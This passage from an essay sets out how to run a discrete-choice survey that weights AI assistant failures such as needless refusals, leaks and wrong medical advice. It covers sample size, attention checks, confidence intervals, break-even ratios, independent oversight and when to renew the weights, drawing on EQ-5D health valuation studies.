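Each description includes what happened to the user, so respondents don't have to guess how often wrong advice makes anyone ill. Participants in Ali and colleagues' study had asked for this kind of information. Respondents also know whose harm they are judging, because each of them is one of the 100 users.

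Every failure has a level of zero, which anchors the scale. With three levels, the analyst can check whether 300 refusals are twice as bad as 150. The numbers differ between attributes because hardly anyone would pay attention to 12 refusals next to 12 leaks. But real assistants presumably leak medical histories far less often than this, so the developer has to assume the ratios also hold at much lower rates.

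The survey includes the benefit because a safer assistant may also be less useful. Without it, the developer couldn't learn from the survey how much help people would give up for fewer leaks.

A picture can show the numbers as coloured dots in a grid of 10,000, and one picture is enough. When Ali and colleagues showed each classifier's results as both a flow chart and a bar chart, they noticed that people looked only at the flow chart after a few rounds.

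Five attributes with three levels each make 243 possible assistants and 29,403 pairs. The researchers could use an efficient design to pick 48 pairs and split them into four blocks of 12, with each respondent answering one block. A later task force report, *Constructing Experimental Designs for Discrete-Choice Experiments*, says that poor understanding of the available techniques and software has made it hard to agree on standards. The researchers should therefore publish the 48 pairs and the rough weights they assumed when choosing them.

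### Checks that respondents can fail

Each respondent answers 14 questions, which is within the usual range of 9 to 16 for health studies. Twelve are used in the estimates, and the other two check respondents' answers. One of these repeats an earlier question, and the other offers two assistants, one of which is better on every attribute. These are the two most common checks of this kind, according to the literature review in *The Sensitivity and Specificity of Repeated and Dominant Choice Tasks*.

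Researchers agree less on what to do with respondents who fail. *Assessing Rationality in Discrete Choice Experiments in Health* reviewed 112 studies, of which 28 included a dominated pair. Between 0% and 21% of respondents chose the worse option, and just under half of the 28 studies excluded participants for doing so.

The logit model assumes that everyone's choices contain random error, so researchers should expect even some attentive people to pick the worse assistant. If the better assistant's utility is higher by 3, the model predicts that 1 / (1 + e^3), or about 5%, of respondents will pick the worse one, which is 28 people out of 600. If 30 people do so, the researchers have no reason to worry. If 120 do, many respondents probably didn't read or understand the question.

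The same applies to the repeated pair. A respondent who picks one assistant 75% of the time will give the same answer twice only about 63% of the time (0.75² + 0.25²). The researchers should therefore compare the number of changed answers with the number the model predicts, instead of treating each changed answer as a mistake.

Researchers can also check the 12 ordinary questions for respondents who always pick the assistant with fewer leaks, whatever else changes. These respondents may care that much about privacy, or they may be using a shortcut to finish sooner. *Strong Preferences or Simplifying Heuristics*, by MacDonald, Gonzalez Sepulveda and colleagues, recommends treating such patterns as unexpected responses that need further inquiry. The main analysis could include everyone, and a second could exclude those who failed a check. *The Internal Validity of Discrete Choice Experiment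 Data*, by Johnson, Yang and Reed, found that few researchers publish the results of their checks, although most data sets allow several.

### How many respondents?

The most common rule for the sample size comes from Orme, who proposed it in 1998. The number of respondents should be at least

500 × L / (J × S),

where L is the largest number of levels of any attribute, J is the number of options in each question, and S is the number of questions per person. Here that gives 500 × 3 / (2 × 12), or 63 people. Orme meant this as a minimum and advised researchers to at least double it, according to *Optimizing the design of a contraceptive microarray patch*.

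Assele, Meulders and Vandebroek, in *Sample size selection for discrete choice experiments using design features*, propose collecting at least 150 choices for every coefficient. Each three-level attribute needs two coefficients, so a model with five such attributes has ten. If each person makes 12 choices, the study needs at least 150 × 10 / 12 = 125 people.

They tested this rule, Orme's and some others on 5,199 simulated designs. Depending on the rule, 20% to 40% of the designs had less than an 80% chance of detecting their weakest effect. The rules did worst when the smallest coefficient was below 0.2. Even under the best rule, about a fifth of those designs needed at least three times the recommended sample.

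The coefficient for 150 refusals will probably be the smallest in the survey on AI harms. It also matters most, because every severity weight is a ratio to a refusal. The researchers should therefore run a pilot with 50 to 100 people. If the coefficient is around 0.1 in the pilot, raising the levels to 300 and 600 refusals would be cheaper than tripling the sample.

If the pilot goes well, the developer may also want separate weights for people who use an assistant every week and people who don't. *Differentiated Care Preferences of Stable Patients on Antiretroviral Therapy in Zambia* cites a recommended minimum of 300 respondents for conclusions about a larger population, although Orme's rule gave only 107 for that study. Applying the minimum of 300 to each group would require 600 respondents.

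### A second method for 100 people

A DCE could give precise but wrong weights if many respondents misread the questions, so some respondents should also answer a different kind of question. Jensen, Sørensen and colleagues offer a model in *Stability of Danish Population Health Preferences Over Time*. To find out whether preferences had changed since 2019, they combined an online DCE of 1,003 respondents with 100 video interviews that included a time trade-off.

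For AI harms, interviewers could use the person trade-off and ask people how many needless refusals would be as bad as one leak, with both failures described as in the online survey. Before varying the number, the interviewer would ask for a quick guess. Ali and colleagues suggest collecting such guesses as a baseline to test whether the longer method predicts people's choices better.

One hundred interviews are too few to detect a small difference between the methods, but they are enough to detect a large one, such as a DCE estimate that a leak is 50 times as bad as a refusal when the median interview answer is 400 times. The researchers should publish both figures rather than average them, because an average would hide the difference.

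### From coefficients to weights

The analyst first checks whether harm rises in proportion to the number of failures. Suppose the coefficients are −0.30 for 150 refusals and −0.60 for 300, so that each refusal subtracts 0.002 from an assistant's utility. If the coefficient for 300 were −0.40 instead, no single weight would describe a refusal, and the developer would need a table of weights for different rates. Suppose the other attributes also pass this check.

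| Attribute | Change in utility for each one | Severity weight |
|---|---|---|
| Needless refusal | −0.002 | 1 |
| Invented fact | −0.010 | 5 |
| Wrong medical advice | −0.040 | 20 |
| Leak | −0.100 | 50 |
| Time saved | +0.004 | −2 |

The analyst gets the weights by dividing each number by the number for a refusal. Time saved has a negative weight because it is a benefit. One answer that saves an hour makes up for two refusals, and 25 such answers make up for one leak.

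These weights apply to failures that had the described consequences. If a wrong medical answer that makes a user ill has a weight of 20, but only one in ten wrong answers does so and the others do no harm, each wrong answer that testers find should count as 2.

The analyst can work out an interval for the leak's weight of 50 from the standard errors of the two coefficients. Suppose these are 0.006 for a leak and 0.00025 for a refusal, or 6% and 12.5% of the coefficients. If the two errors are unrelated, the relative error of the ratio is about

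√(0.06² + 0.125²) = 0.139.

For a 95% interval, she divides and multiplies 50 by e^(1.96 × 0.139), which is 1.31. The interval runs from 38 to 66. For only one of the two groups of 300 people, it would be wider, at 34 to 73. Narrowing it to within 20% of the estimate for the whole sample would take about 1,330 respondents. (In practice, she would probably resample whole respondents by computer, because 12 answers from one person aren't independent.)

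Most of the uncertainty comes from the refusals, so better information about leaks would hardly reduce it. The interval covers only sampling error, and a different description of the leak could move the weight well outside it.

### When do the weights change the decision?

Suppose assistant A has 10 severe and 100 mild failures in testing, while assistant B has 30 severe failures and no mild ones. If a severe failure is r times as bad as a mild one, A scores 10r + 100 and B scores 30r. The two tie when 20r = 100, so the break-even ratio is 5.

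| Severe ÷ mild | Total for A | Total for B | Lower total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.88 | 118.8 | 56.4 | B |
| 5 | 150 | 150 | tie |
| 15 | 250 | 450 | A |

The ratios of 1.88 and 15 are roughly what the Facebook survey gave for the same two types of content, the first using a five-point scale and the second using amounts of money. A developer who wanted to release B could justify it by choosing the five-point scale, and nobody who saw only the totals would notice.

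The break-even ratio makes this harder. It is the difference in mild failures divided by the difference in severe ones, so it depends only on the test results. Developers should report it beside every total, for example: "A scores 250 and B scores 450. A has the lower total if a severe failure is more than 5 times as bad as a mild one. We estimated the ratio at 15 from our survey, with a 95% interval of 9 to 21." A reader who distrusts the survey can then judge whether a severe failure is more than 5 times as bad, which is much easier than naming an exact ratio.

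If the survey's interval were 3 to 9, the developer couldn't say which assistant does less harm. She could recruit more respondents, or choose on other grounds and say so.

The break-even ratio is uncertain too, because testers would find slightly different numbers of failures in another set of requests. If severe failures occur independently, the difference of 20 between the assistants has a standard error of √(10 + 30), or about 6.3. The true difference could plausibly be from 8 to 32, which puts the break-even ratio between about 3 and 13, even if we ignore the uncertainty about mild failures. A ratio of 15 still favors A and 1.88 still favors B, but a survey result of 7 would not clearly favor either, and more testing would then help more than a larger survey.

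If there are several kinds of failure, the analyst can fix all the weights but one and calculate the break-even value of that one. In the earlier example with leaks, wrong advice and refusals, if wrong advice has a weight of 5, A has the lower total when a leak is more than 10 times as bad as a refusal.

### Who should oversee the study?

The developer who pays for the survey has an interest in the result, so other people should be able to stop or correct the survey. The new UK value set for the EQ-5D-5L is a good model because its researchers had to satisfy critics of the rejected English set. They published their plan, *UK Valuation of EQ-5D-5L, a Generic Measure of Health-Related Quality of Life* (Rowen, Mukuria and colleagues, 2023), before the results. A table in the plan lists each criticism, with what the researchers would do about it or why they would do nothing.

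The independent quality control team checked the data after the pilot and again when about 20%, 40% and 60% of the interviews were complete. Each time, the researchers needed the steering group's approval to continue. A survey on AI harms could use the same stages. If a fifth of the first 120 respondents choose the plainly worse assistant, the researchers can rewrite the question before spending the rest of the budget.

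The steering group included the economist Charles Manski, who had written one of the expert reports on the English value set for NICE. An AI developer could likewise invite someone who has publicly criticised its evaluations, along with users, a regulator and perhaps a competitor.

Rowen and colleagues also decided in advance how to choose between statistical models. They checked first whether worse health always got a lower value, then compared the number of statistically significant coefficients, two standard measures of fit, and the average prediction error, giving priority to the earlier test when results conflicted. A rule like this matters even more for AI harms, because a developer who tries ten statistical models may find one that favors the version she wants to release.

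The UK study wasn't fully independent of its funder, the EuroQol Research Foundation, which is responsible for the questionnaire. According to the published plan, the funder had no role in the study's design, but EuroQol's executive committee gave final approval to the protocol. Other researchers have to request the data from EuroQol, and Rowen and colleagues concede that this is less open than a public archive. An AI developer should pay for the AI harms survey without having a veto over it, and the data should go straight into a public archive.

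### When should the weights be renewed?

Preferences can change enough in a decade to matter. Liao, Yang and Luo compared older and newer EQ-5D-5L values for China and Singapore in *Is There a Shelf Life for EQ-5D Value Sets*. The last column, calculated from their figures, divides the loss from the worst state by the loss from the state closest to full health.

| Study | Highest value below full health | Lowest value | Largest loss ÷ smallest loss |
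|---|---|---|---|
| China, 2012 | 0.881 | −0.339 | 11 |
| China, 2023 | 0.967 | −0.541 | 47 |
| Singapore, 2014–2015 | 0.823 | −0.569 | 9 |
| Singapore, 2023–2024 | 0.960 | −0.653 | 41 |

The ratio more than quadrupled in both countries, mainly because the smallest loss shrank. The researchers note that better interviewing methods and changes in the population may explain part of the difference. In Denmark, Jensen and colleagues found no significant change in the time trade-off values over five years, although with 100 interviews they could have missed a moderate one. In their discrete-choice experiment, mobility and self-care had gained importance relative to pain and anxiety.

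I expect weights for AI harms to go out of date sooner, because the consequences of a failure can change even if people's values don't. A refusal delays someone by ten minutes while another source is easy to find, but does much more harm once people rely on the assistant for everything. An assistant that can send emails and spend money can also fail in ways that the survey didn't list. The developer should commission a new survey whenever a description no longer matches what usually happens to users, or when a new kind of failure becomes common. I would also limit the use of any set of weights to about three years, though no evidence on AI harms supports that exact number.

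A small yearly survey could detect only large changes in the weights. With 200 respondents, the weight of a leak relative to a refusal would have to rise by about 70% before the change could be distinguished from noise. The survey could still be useful if the break-even ratio in a recent decision was far from the surveyed ratio, since only a large change would then alter the decision.

The new survey should repeat some of the old questions word for word. According to NICE's *The EQ-5D-5L*, people now seem less willing to give up years of life to avoid poor health, but the questionnaire also changed. If 200 people had answered the old questions again, researchers could have separated the change in willingness from the effect of the new questionnaire.

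The developer also has to decide whether to rescore past results when the weights change. NICE said the new value set would not trigger automatic reviews of its earlier recommendations, which spares companies and patients a great deal of disruption. But rescoring an AI assistant's old test results takes only minutes, so the developer can publish totals with both the old and the new weights for at least one release. Readers can then tell whether an assistant improved or only its scoring changed.
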